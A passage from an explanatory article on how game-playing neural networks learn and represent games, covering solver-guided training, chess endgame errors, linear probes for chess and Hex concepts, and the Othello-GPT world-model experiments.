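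Adding a column rules out this copying strategy, because the arms are no longer equal. On 9×10 and 10×11 boards, the ordinary program made a mistake on the first move of every game. The researchers then added a third term to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

L = L_policy + L_value + λ·L_aux

The new term is small when the network gives high probability to the moves the solver rates best. The solver labelled positions from the program's own games, and the search was unchanged.

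| Game | Training | Games without a mistake | Solver's choice in full games | Solver's choice in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp 9×10 | ordinary | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp 9×10 | with solver | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10×11 | ordinary | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp 10×11 | with solver | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four | ordinary | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 33 of 56 |
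| Connect Four | with solver | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 43 of 56 |

Both versions used the same network design, so the ordinary program's failures in Chomp came largely from its training signal. Giving the network the last three positions instead of one didn't help. With three positions, it matched the solver in only 48% of full-game moves on the smaller board and 46% on the larger.

It is much less clear how far the improvement generalises. On the 10×11 board, the solver-trained program played perfectly from the start of the game but got six of 35 random positions wrong. Kong and colleagues suggest that a program that plays perfectly may be brittle in positions that perfect play never reaches. In Zhou and Riis's terms, such a program would be a champion but not an expert. On the 9×10 board, however, the solver-trained program handled every random position correctly but made mistakes in 26 of its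 60 games. The random samples are small, and the study doesn't separate positions that had occurred in self-play from those that hadn't.

The Connect Four scores are also harsher than they look. The solver ranks faster wins and slower losses higher, so a move can count as wrong without changing the result. In one printed game, the ordinary program was already losing when it chose a move that lost sooner, and this was scored as an error. Other errors did change the result, such as the opening disc in the sixth column in the same game, which turned a won position into a lost one. The winning first move is in the centre.

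### Chess endgames

Chess is too large to solve from the starting position, but researchers have solved every position with up to seven pieces, kings included, and stored the outcomes under perfect play in endgame tables. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, took nine endgames with three or four pieces and tested Leela Chess Zero on every position where at least one move would change the result. They compared a weak network from early in training with a strong one, and counted every move that gave away a win or a draw.

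| Endgame | Positions | Mistakes: weak network alone | Mistakes: strong network alone | Mistakes: strong network with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and pawn against king | 8,596 | 390 | 5 | 0 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 252 | 0 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 20,884 | 423 |

In pawn-against-pawn endgames, the strong network made mistakes in 0.44% of positions and the weak one in 10%. The strong network probably encountered some of these endgames during self-play, so some of its correct moves may come from memory. Haque and colleagues didn't count how many it had encountered.

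With queen against rook, only 3.4% of the positions are draws. The strong network, without search, went wrong in 2.0% of the draws but only 0.15% of the wins. This would be expected if the network leans towards the usual result for the material on the board, much as a vote of neighbours does in Nim. But in several other endgames, draws were easier for the network than wins.

Haque and colleagues also grouped positions by the number of moves to checkmate. The network alone made more errors at distances that are rare in the table. With 400 search simulations, errors remained only where mate was far off. Researchers can use these patterns to predict failures to some extent. Lack of practice may cause the errors, but this is a guess, because distances that are rare in the table may not be rare in self-play games.

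Search can also introduce mistakes. In one position, the policy ranked the winning move first, but the value network rated a drawing move slightly higher. Searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose the draw, and the win was found only after more than 2,000 simulations. A complete program can therefore make a mistake because of its value network even when its policy is right.

In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) looked for visible features of a position that predict errors, using both programs without search. In won positions with a rook against a pawn, Leela's network erred in about 0.14% of cases when White was attacking the pawn and 1.6% when the pawn was safe. This makes sense because capturing the last pawn is often the simplest way to win. But Stockfish's network showed the opposite pattern when White had a queen and a rook against the pawn, with error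 rates of about 0.39% when the pawn was under attack and 0.08% when it was safe. A rule that predicts errors for one network and endgame may fail for another, so researchers have to test it for each combination.

### What a network can represent and what training finds

Zhou and Riis describe parity as a "representational bottleneck", but networks can represent Nim's rule perfectly well. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, had a language model write out all the weights of several game-playing networks from the rules, without any training. For two bits a and b, the networks can compute exclusive-or as

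XOR(a, b) = ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1),

where ReLU, a standard operation in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If both bits are 1, this gives 2 − 2 = 0. If just one is 1, it gives 1 − 0 = 1. A three-pile Nim network that uses this identity has 4,323 weights and plays correctly in every position. Zhou and Riis used a different type of network, but they too cite earlier networks with fixed weights that compute parity exactly. What their experiments show is that training failed to find such weights.

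But a short rule doesn't always produce a small network. In Wythoff's game, a two-pile relative of Nim, the lost positions follow a formula based on the golden ratio, which is irrational. No network of fixed size built from these operations can apply the formula exactly to piles of every size, so Garrido Merchán had to store the lost positions one by one.

He met a harder problem in two chess endgames that take up to 16 and 10 moves to win. Compact networks built from tactical rules found an immediate checkmate in 84.9% and 100% of cases. Against an opponent that resisted as well as possible, they won only 0.57% and 9.13% of games. The version that plays both endgames perfectly contains a separate unit for every position. If x is the current position written as n zeros and ones, s is a stored position and z is the number of zeros in s, the unit computes

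ReLU(x·(2s − 1) + z − (n − 1)).

This equals 1 if x and s are identical and 0 otherwise. When a unit outputs 1, the network plays the move stored with that unit, so the weights encode Shannon's dictionary of positions.

The endgame network gets every position right purely by recalling stored answers. The Nim network is also perfect but stores no positions, and a test over all positions can't tell the two apart. Withholding positions would, because an endgame network built from nine-tenths of the table would have no stored answers for the rest. A trained network may therefore not have learned a procedure even if an exact solver confirms all its answers, so researchers need to either test it on positions held out of training or examine its internal computations.

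### Checks that need no solver

Most chess positions have too many pieces for any table of known answers, but researchers can catch some errors by comparing positions that must have the same value. Swapping the colours of all the pieces, turning the board round and letting the other side move leaves the player to move with the same prospects as before. Fluri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, built such tests for Leela Chess Zero, giving it 400 simulations per position. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

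The researchers used 400,000 positions from a database of games for the mirroring test and for two tests that compare evaluations before and after a move. When a player has only one legal move, the evaluation from that player's point of view should be the same before and after it. The evaluation should also stay about the same after a move that Leela recommends, because the earlier evaluation is already based on playing that move.

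A further test used 200,000 artificial positions with no pawns or castling rights, in which both sides had the same four pieces besides their kings. Positions like these are rare in master games, so the test also covers positions that are unfamiliar to Leela. Without pawns, which move in only one direction, the board can be rotated or reflected without changing the game. For each position, Fluri and colleagues measured the largest difference between Leela's evaluations of the equivalent boards.

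A large difference proves that at least one of the evaluations is wrong, but not which one. It also suggests that the program's evaluation depends on the board's orientation, as it would if the program relied on resemblance to familiar positions. Agreement proves much less, because a program can be wrong in the same way about every version of a position. In Nim, the order of the piles doesn't affect who wins, so reordering them would be a similar test. A network that rated every position as won would pass this test on every board and still be wrong about all 384 lost positions of the five-pile game.

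## What does finding a human concept inside a network show?

The tests described so far use only a network's outputs. To see how the network produces them, researchers have to examine its activations. The simplest tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict one property of the position, such as whether the king is in check, from the activations at one layer. If a probe succeeds, the property may be one of the features that new positions share with familiar ones.

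### How a linear probe works

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, which had never seen a human game. For a concept such as "has the bishop pair", their procedure has four steps:

1. Write a function c(x) that gives the concept's value for any position x. Here it is 1 if the player to move has one bishop on light squares and one on dark squares, and 0 if not.
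2. Run the network on a large set of positions and record the activations z(x) at one layer. Each of the 20 layers in AlphaZero's network produces 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 of them per position.
3. Find the weights w and the constant b that best turn those activations into the concept's value. The network's own weights stay fixed.
4. Measure how well the fitted probe predicts the concept on positions that played no part in the fitting.

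For a concept with a range of values, such as a score for king safety, the probe predicts ĉ(x) = w·z(x) + b. Fitting it means choosing w and b to minimise

(1/N) Σₙ (c(xₙ) − ĉ(xₙ))² + λ(Σᵢ|wᵢ| + |b|).

The first term is the average squared error over the N training positions. The second is a penalty on large weights, with its strength set by λ. It pushes most of the 16,384 weights to zero, so the probe uses only a small share of the activations. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe converts w·z(x) + b into a probability with the function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

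The score for a concept with a range of values is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c̄ is the concept's average value and the sums run over the test positions. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept and rescaled the accuracy so that coin-flipping scores 0 and perfection scores 1.

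Researchers deliberately use a weak probe. A powerful one could use the locations of the pieces to work out whether a player has the bishop pair, so its success would reveal nothing about the network. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the network's activations. The board already determines the value of every such concept, so a high score doesn't mean that the network has added information. McGrath and colleagues point out that an encrypted image contains the same information as the original but is much harder to read. A network's layers can do the reverse, turning information that is hard to extract into a form that a weighted sum can read.

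### What a score has to beat

A probe's score means little unless researchers compare it with the score the same probe gets without the trained network. For example, they can fit the probe to the raw board. AlphaZero's input lists the location of every piece, so a probe can read the total value of one player's pieces directly from it. A high score for that concept at layer 10 therefore doesn't show that the network learned it.

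The raw-board score also depends on the probe's restrictions. McGrath and colleagues could read each player's total from the input, but they could read the difference between the totals only after training. Yet subtraction is linear, so an unrestricted linear probe could compute the difference from the input as well. The penalty on weights must have stopped the probe from using enough of the board. The higher score in the trained network shows that the network stores the difference in few activations.

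Another comparison uses an untrained network. Its random weights turn the input into thousands of new numbers, some of which may correlate with a concept by chance. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022) describes a network for chess on a 6×6 board that could represent some of the tested concepts before training, probably because it was large and had connections that carried the input forward. Without this comparison, a researcher could mistakenly credit training with those concepts.

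The last comparison replaces the concept with arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced it for language models. They gave each word a random label, kept it the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a probe to predict it. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on the arbitrary labels.

In one case, a trained language model and a random baseline gave similar accuracy on parts of speech, but the trained model gave much higher selectivity.

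McGrath and colleagues instead drew a separate random number for every position, and their probes scored zero at every layer. This check is weaker than it looks, because the random numbers for the test positions were unrelated to those for the training positions, so even a very powerful probe would have scored about zero. In Hewitt and Liang's version, a probe can succeed by memorising labels, because words from the training set appear again in the test.

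The arbitrary-label control has critics too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects that the best solution to an arbitrary-label task is pure memorisation, unlike a real linguistic task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on arbitrary labels fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one, so the control does not measure the probe's power alone. For chess, the raw board and the untrained network are more informative comparisons.

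### What probes read from AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues tested 93 concepts from Stockfish 8 and 116 that they programmed themselves, such as forks, pins and isolated pawns. Stockfish is a convenient source because, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains, it evaluated positions with a handwritten formula until version 12, released in 2020. Its terms, such as mobility and king safety, are ready-made definitions of human concepts.

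The positions came from 100,000 human games. After removing duplicates, the researchers used up to 100,000 positions to fit each probe and 30,000 to test it. They split the data by position rather than by game, so a typical test position shares its game with about one training position. This may raise the scores a little, but it should also raise them for the raw board and the untrained network. The test positions were new to the probe, but some may have come up in AlphaZero's self-play, so a high score isn't direct evidence about positions new to the network.

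The researchers repeated the procedure at every layer and at many points in a training run of one million steps. The table gives some of the results.

| Concept | How well a probe could read it |
|---|---|
| Total value of one player's pieces | Well everywhere, even from the raw board and before training |
| Stockfish 8's overall score | r² above 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 steps on |
| Player to move is in check, or can capture the queen | Better and better over the early layers |
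| Opponent threatens mate in one | Better and better through the whole network |
| Stockfish 8's scores for threats and for piece imbalance | Best at an early layer, then much worse |
| Number of own pawns on squares of the same colour as one's only bishop | Poorly even at the best layer |

For many concepts, scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps, then rose quickly. In the trained network, scores typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. Litman (2026) notes in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* that the bishop pair was clearest in the middle to late layers, very late in training. A second training run of AlphaZero gave similar results.

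The rise for captures and checks is gradual because each operation in AlphaZero's network combines information only from neighbouring squares. It takes several layers to connect a bishop with a queen at the other end of a diagonal, so the earliest layers can register a possible capture only if the two pieces are close together.

The poor scores are harder to interpret. Many of them concern pawns, which are more numerous than any other type of piece, so a probe limited to a few activations may miss information the network has. A low score for "threats" could also mean that the network detects the same threats as Stockfish but weighs them differently.

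McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where a probe predicting Stockfish's overall score from AlphaZero's activations was furthest off. In 12 of them the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function, like Shannon's formula, miscounts in the middle of a queen exchange, and Stockfish relies on search to correct the error. AlphaZero's activations seem to reflect the coming capture already. The researchers see this as a sign of minimal look-ahead, though a dozen extreme cases can't establish how the network accounts for the capture.

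### From concepts to moves

To connect concepts with the network's output, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict AlphaZero's value from the concepts alone, with

v̂(x) = tanh(w·c(x) + b),

where c(x) is now a list of concept values and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. When the list contained only the differences in the number of pawns, knights and so on, the fitted weights approached the usual piece values after about 128,000 training steps. With broader concepts, material mattered early, while king safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps.

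AlphaZero's openings changed at around the same time. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, the total probability its policy network gave to four standard replies to the king's-pawn opening grew from 20% to 80%. Its choice of first move narrowed over the whole run, from about equal probability for all 20 legal moves, an entropy of 4.32 bits, to 2.86 bits on average. Human first moves became more varied over time, rising from 0.33 bits in recorded games before 1800, when almost everyone opened with the king's pawn, to 1.87 bits in top-level play at the end of the twentieth century.

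Different training runs also settled on different openings. In the Ruy Lopez, Black has two main replies, a knight move and a pawn move, that many experts now consider equally good. Two runs gave the knight move a probability of 93% and 89%, and two others gave the pawn move 89% and 86%. A list of the concepts the network encodes would be little help in predicting which move would get the higher probability in a given run. This may not matter much for playing strength, but it means the concepts leave much of the policy unexplained.

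### Which comes first in Hex

A network could encode a concept and still play as if it didn't. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, therefore tested encoding and play separately in an AlphaZero-style program for Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The researchers used nine patterns that Hex players learn. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces of one colour separated by two empty cells that both touch each piece. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

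For the probes, the researchers generated 2,500 boards per concept. On the boards without the concept, they scattered the pieces that would have formed the pattern. As a control, they scrambled the cells of every board in the same way and fitted new probes to the network's activations on the scrambled boards. The scrambled boards contain the same information, but what the network has learned about Hex should no longer help the probes. The probes easily detected two patterns near the edge of the board, but they did nearly as well on the scrambled boards, perhaps because these patterns can occur in few places.

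To test play, the researchers built 100 boards per concept on which the program had to use the pattern or lose. For example, if the opponent entered a bridge, only replying in the other cell would win. By the end of training, the program passed these tests for all the patterns that help to connect pieces. The boards were artificial and may never have come up in self-play, so passing is some evidence of generalisation. However, every test required the program to stop an opponent who was about to win, so a general tendency to block could partly explain the success.

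The program did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result no matter which player fills them. At the end of training it still wasted moves on them in 25% of the tests, and probes detected them less well than most other patterns. This isn't necessarily bad play, because if the result is already certain, a wasted move doesn't change it, and training gives the program no reason to avoid one.

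Lovering and colleagues recorded when each measure first rose 5% above its starting level. The program began to do better on the tests of play before the probes began to detect the patterns better. The complete program, with search, also improved before the policy network alone. The researchers suggest that the program first finds how to use a pattern through search, and that the network learns it later because the network is trained to imitate the moves that search selects. Another possibility is that the network encoded the patterns earlier in a form that a linear probe can't detect. In either case, a program can use a concept correctly while probes find little sign of it in the network.

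The best layer for detecting a pattern also depended on the rest of the board. Probes detected a bridge best in the last layers when it was enough to win at once, and in the middle layers when it was useful but not yet decisive.

### Do the concepts carry over to Chess960?

If a network relies on concepts to handle new positions, those concepts should still be detectable inside it when the positions are unusual. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested this on the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They used Chess960, where such networks also play less well. They took positions for six strategic concepts from a collection of 1,500 standard positions chosen by experts. Strong players then labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept.

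The researchers tried three kinds of probe at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. The table shows the accuracy of the best kind, which looks for a direction in the activations along which positions with the concept score higher than those without it. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Concept | Fitted and tested on standard chess (%) | Fitted on standard, tested on Chess960 (%) | Fitted and tested on Chess960 (%) |
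|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn | 83.3 | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawn | 84.6 | 75.8 | 68.7 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 | 74.6 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 65.6 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 76.5 |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy from standard chess to Chess960 as 10–20%, but across all three probes it ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. With so few Chess960 positions, the figure for any one concept is imprecise. Still, accuracy fell for every concept with every probe, so the drop is probably real.

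Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and lacks abstract understanding. Their results don't establish this, because the probe, rather than the network, may be failing to generalise. In standard games, a knight outpost tends to come with certain pawn formations, and a probe can score well by detecting these. If those formations are less common in Chess960, the probe's accuracy will fall even if the network represents outposts as reliably as before. Fitting the same probe to the raw board would help test this. If its accuracy fell by as much, there would be no reason to attribute the drop to the network, but the researchers don't report this comparison.

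The last column is some evidence that the concepts carry over. On Chess960, probes fitted to standard positions averaged 73.9%, and probes fitted to Chess960 itself averaged 72.0%. The Chess960 probes were fitted to far fewer positions, which may have lowered their average. But a direction found in ordinary chess clearly keeps much of its meaning when the starting position changes.

Accuracy also fell with depth, from 70–85% in layers 2 to 5 to 50–65% at layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues infer that the early layers represent chess as people do and the later ones move away from human concepts. A simpler explanation is that the early layers are close to the input. Two of the three probes used the activations for the move the network had chosen, and the move alone can reveal the concept. For example, a g-pawn move strongly suggests the concept "advancing the f-, g- or h-pawn". McGrath and colleagues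 did test the raw input in AlphaZero, and found that most concepts became easier to read over the first half of the network.

### Encoded, but is it used?

A successful probe shows that activations correlate with a concept, but the network may never use those activations. The network may also encode something that accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself. Testing on new positions doesn't rule this out if the two also occur together there.

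Piece imbalance may be an example of an unused concept. McGrath and colleagues could read Stockfish's score for it from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last layer, and the score had almost no weight in predicting the network's value. The early layers might still use piece imbalance to compute something else.

Such questions are hard to settle by editing the position, because chess concepts depend on each other. Suppose a player's queen is under attack and also shields the king from check. Moving the queen to safety would expose the king, so the edit changes two concepts at once. Researchers can instead change the network's activations directly to test whether it uses the information a probe detects, but this may put the network in a state that no real position produces.

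Without intervening on the network, researchers could also check whether it plays badly on the boards where the probe fails to detect the concept. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't do this for Hex. They compared averages over many boards, which can't identify the positions where the network will go wrong. If probe errors coincided with bad moves, researchers could use probes to predict failures on unseen positions.

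Probes can also detect only concepts that someone has labelled. In AlphaZero, scores for most concepts stopped rising around layer 10, and McGrath and colleagues think that the remaining layers either select moves or compute things that are not on their list of concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) argue that studying a machine through human concepts restricts what people can discover in it, and they search for concepts without using labels.

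### What timing and location can rule out

McGrath and colleagues accept that their probes measure correlation, not causation, but argue that comparisons across training steps and layers are still informative. They fitted every probe the same way to the same positions, so if the score for a concept jumps between two training steps, the network's activations must have changed.

This narrows the possible explanations of the network's play. If probes can't read a concept at 16,000 steps, an explanation of good play at that stage can't simply assume that the network represents the concept linearly. Probes also read the threat of mate in one more accurately in late layers than in early ones, so the early layers are less likely to have the complete answer already.

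The timing also agrees with a human judgement. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who co-wrote the study, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before he had seen the other results. The version from 32,000 training steps beat the one from 16,000 in all 100 games, which he attributed to a better grasp of what the pieces are worth. He thought the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety. Material also became important for predicting the network's value before king safety did.

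Evidence about where a concept is located needs more caution, because the layers that matter for a move can change even when the weights don't. Litman studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players and takes the player's rating as an input. He switched off its attention heads, which pass information between squares, one at a time and measured how much each affected the network's score for a given move. When he raised the rating from 700 to 2500, the average depth of the heads that mattered for knight forks increased by 0.88 layers. If changing one input can do this, a map of concepts based on ordinary games may not hold for unusual positions, and researchers would have to repeat the measurements there.

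## Does a network use the board state it encodes?

To test whether a network uses the board state that a probe decodes, researchers change the network's activations until the probe decodes a different position, then check whether the network's moves change to match. The best-studied case is Othello-GPT, a transformer that receives only a list of moves, so any board state it encodes must come from its own computation.

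### Learning Othello from lists of moves

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. All trapped discs then flip to the mover's colour. A player with no legal move passes. One move can flip discs along several lines, so the colour of a disc may depend on moves at the other end of the board.

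In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) wrote each game as a sequence of tile names, such as E6, and trained an eight-layer network to predict the next name. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. Neither version received the rules or information about which tiles are neighbours. The random games contain no strategy, so good play for that version means only legal play.

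On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on random games and 5.17% of the time after training on championship games. An untrained network's top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time.

To test whether the network was recalling games from its training data, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves, and trained a new network on 20 million of the remaining random games. Its error rate on the missing quarter of the game tree was 0.02%. None of these move sequences were in its training data, so it can't have been recalling them.

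This is clear evidence that the network generalises, but not to a new kind of position. The four possible first moves are equivalent by symmetry, so the withheld games are the same kind of game as the others. Different move orders can also lead to the same board, and Li and colleagues note that some boards in the test games may have appeared in training.

### Why "mine or theirs" is easier to read than "black or white"

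Li and colleagues then fitted probes to read the state of each tile (black, white or empty) from the activations. Linear probes did badly, with a best error rate of 20.4%, compared with 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer, which can compute more than a weighted sum, reached 1.7%, compared with 25.4% at best on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network encodes the board in a nonlinear form.

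Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the problem was the choice of labels. They relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player to move and "theirs" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives each probe's highest accuracy across all layers.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing each tile's most common state at that point in the game | 61.8 |
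| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7 |
| Linear probe for mine, theirs or empty | 99.6 |

The relabelling suits the task because Othello's rules are the same for both players. Whether the network is predicting a move for Black or White, it only needs to know which discs belong to the mover. To recover a disc's colour from this encoding, a probe has to combine whether the disc is "mine" with whether Black is to move. The disc is white if exactly one of these is true and black otherwise. This is an exclusive-or, which no weighted sum of the two facts can compute. The 75% score is about what a linear probe would get by identifying every empty tile and guessing the colour of the rest, since about half the tiles are empty on average over a game.

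Even an accuracy of 99.6% needs a baseline, because the move list already reveals which tiles are occupied and who played on each. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares probes with a baseline built from the moves, which gives the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. Only a probe's improvement over this baseline can count as evidence that the network tracks flips. In this comparison, support for an internal board is strongest for the mine-or-theirs encoding. Nanda and colleagues also found that a linear probe could read directly from the network which discs the latest move had flipped, with an F1 score (which balances missed flips against false alarms) of 97%.

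Researchers have found this result in several network designs. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, could read the board with a linear probe even from a single-layer network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven language models all learned the board layout from Othello games.

### Changing one disc inside the network

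Li and colleagues illustrate their intervention with a position that has a white disc on E6. They wanted to know whether the network would predict different moves if its activations encoded a black disc there instead.

1. They gave the network the moves of an unfinished game and ran it as far as an early layer. In the most successful version this was layer 4.
2. They took the activations x at the latest move and let the nonlinear probe p read the board from them. It read a white disc on E6.
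3. They defined a target board B′, the same in every respect except that E6 is black.
4. They adjusted the activations, a little at a time, to bring the probe's reading closer to the target: x ← x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x. Here L is the probe's error when measured against B′, and α sets the size of each adjustment. The weights of the network and the probe stayed fixed.
5. They passed the new activations to the next layer. That layer also drew on activations from earlier moves, which still encoded the original board, and it partly restored the white disc. The researchers therefore repeated the adjustment after every layer up to the last.
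6. They took the network's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on B′, and counted both the illegal moves on this list and the legal moves missing from it.

Across 1,000 such cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when its predictions from before the intervention are scored against the same target boards. Each wrong move counts as two errors, one for itself and one for the legal move it displaces, so 0.12 errors is about one wrong move in every 17 cases.

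A second set of 1,000 cases used target boards that no legal game can reach. The average was even lower, at 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the intervention. The network can't have memorized the legal moves for these boards, so the layers after the intervention must be working them out from the encoded board.

With the mine-or-theirs encoding, Nanda and colleagues needed only one addition per layer to change a tile's encoded state. The linear probe has a direction in the activations for each state of each tile. Adding the "mine" direction for a tile turned its disc into one of the mover's own, with 0.10 errors, and adding the "empty" direction erased the disc, with 0.02 errors.

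Li and colleagues also mapped which tiles matter for a given prediction by changing the encoded state of each tile in turn and recording how far the probability of the network's top move fell. In the network trained on random games, the tiles with a large effect were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other tiles mattered too, as one would expect if that network also takes into account how good a move is.

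This is much stronger evidence than a probe score, but it covers only half of the network's task. To predict a legal move, the network must first compute the board from the move list and then find the legal moves on that board. The interventions replace the result of the first step, so they test only the second. They also leave all but one disc unchanged. A network that reliably finds the legal moves on its internal board will still fail in a new position if that board is wrong.

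Late in the game, the network also seems to have a way of predicting moves without the full board. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which a probe could read all 64 tiles correctly with the earliest at which the network's legal moves were all correct. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and increasingly often as the game went on. They suggest that when few tiles are empty and most of those are legal moves, a simpler test may be enough, such as whether a tile is empty and surrounded by the mover's own discs. The full board still has some influence, because interventions after move 30 worked almost as well as before, with 0.112 errors. The two methods may give different answers in some positions, which would be good places to look for mistakes.

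### A chess network with an internal board

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) repeated the experiment in chess. He trained a language model to predict the next character in records of real games. Linear probes could read the board from its activations, and editing the encoded board affected the model's predictions. The model also encoded an estimate of the players' skill, which helps predict the next move in games between people. Adding a "high skill" direction to the activations raised the model's win rate by up to 2.6 times.

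Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, found a much weaker link between the encoded board and the move. They trained 24 chess networks, varying the set of games and the training objective. They then had an opponent choose legal moves that made the board probe as inaccurate as possible. If the networks relied on the encoded board, this opponent should have led them into more illegal moves than one that moved at random, but often it did not. In the network trained on 16 million Lichess games with ordinary next-move prediction, only 19% of the illegal moves would have been legal on the board that the probe read. In the other cases, the probe's board was accurate enough to rule out the move that the network chose.

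These results don't necessarily contradict Karvonen's. Balogh and Jelasity fitted their probes to the last layer, where the network needs only its choice of move. If earlier layers had already used the board to make that choice, any board information left in the last layer would have little connection with the output. Their results do show that a network can encode the board accurately and still make an illegal move, so an accurate encoding isn't enough to predict legal play.

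### What computes the board

A program that follows an Othello game would start from the four central discs and update the board after each move. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it can't do this over a full game, and its layers must work on many moves at once.

The simplest part of the board state to compute is which tiles are empty. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer copy the names of all the tiles played so far to the current move. A probe for "empty" was right 76.8% of the time before this step and 98.9% after it. Some heads collect information only from the mover's own earlier moves and others only from the opponent's, which fits the mine-or-theirs encoding.

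Flips are harder. Lin and colleagues found a neuron (a single unit) in an early layer that seems to follow a rule about one row of the board. If A4 is the latest move and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron pushes the encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is right if the move traps discs along that row, because the trapped discs now belong to the player who just moved. But the rule doesn't depend on the discs' colours. If the move was legal because of a different line, and B4 and C4 hold opposing discs with an empty tile beyond them, nothing in the row should flip. Other neurons would then have to cancel the error.

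In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for such rules systematically. For each neuron they fitted a decision tree, which predicts a number by asking a short series of yes-or-no questions. The questions could concern the state of any tile, the latest move, or which discs had just flipped. Each tree could ask up to four questions in a row, and the researchers fitted them on 6,000 games. They then turned the branches that ended in high activation into rules, such as "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", which describes a diagonal that makes C0 a legal move. (They number the rows from 0.)

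In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons, or 45%. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with the trees' output, but accuracy fell sharply when they removed the neurons, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore capture much of what these neurons contribute, though more than half of the layer's neurons did not meet the 70% threshold.

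They also tested individual rules. For each playable tile, they chose one pattern that made it a legal move and switched off the neurons whose rules matched that pattern. If the rules are right, the tile's probability should fall when that pattern makes it legal and change much less when a different pattern does. Outside the 12 tiles around the starting discs, where the method worked less well, the probability fell by 0.062 with the chosen pattern and 0.031 with a different one. It dropped below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases with the chosen pattern and 8% with the other.

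With the neurons switched off, the average drop in a move's probability was twice as large for the chosen pattern as for other patterns. Singh and colleagues describe the effect as five to ten times stronger, but that ratio counts only the largest drops. Most moves kept over a tenth of their probability, so the network must have other ways to recognise the same patterns, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge.

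### Many local rules

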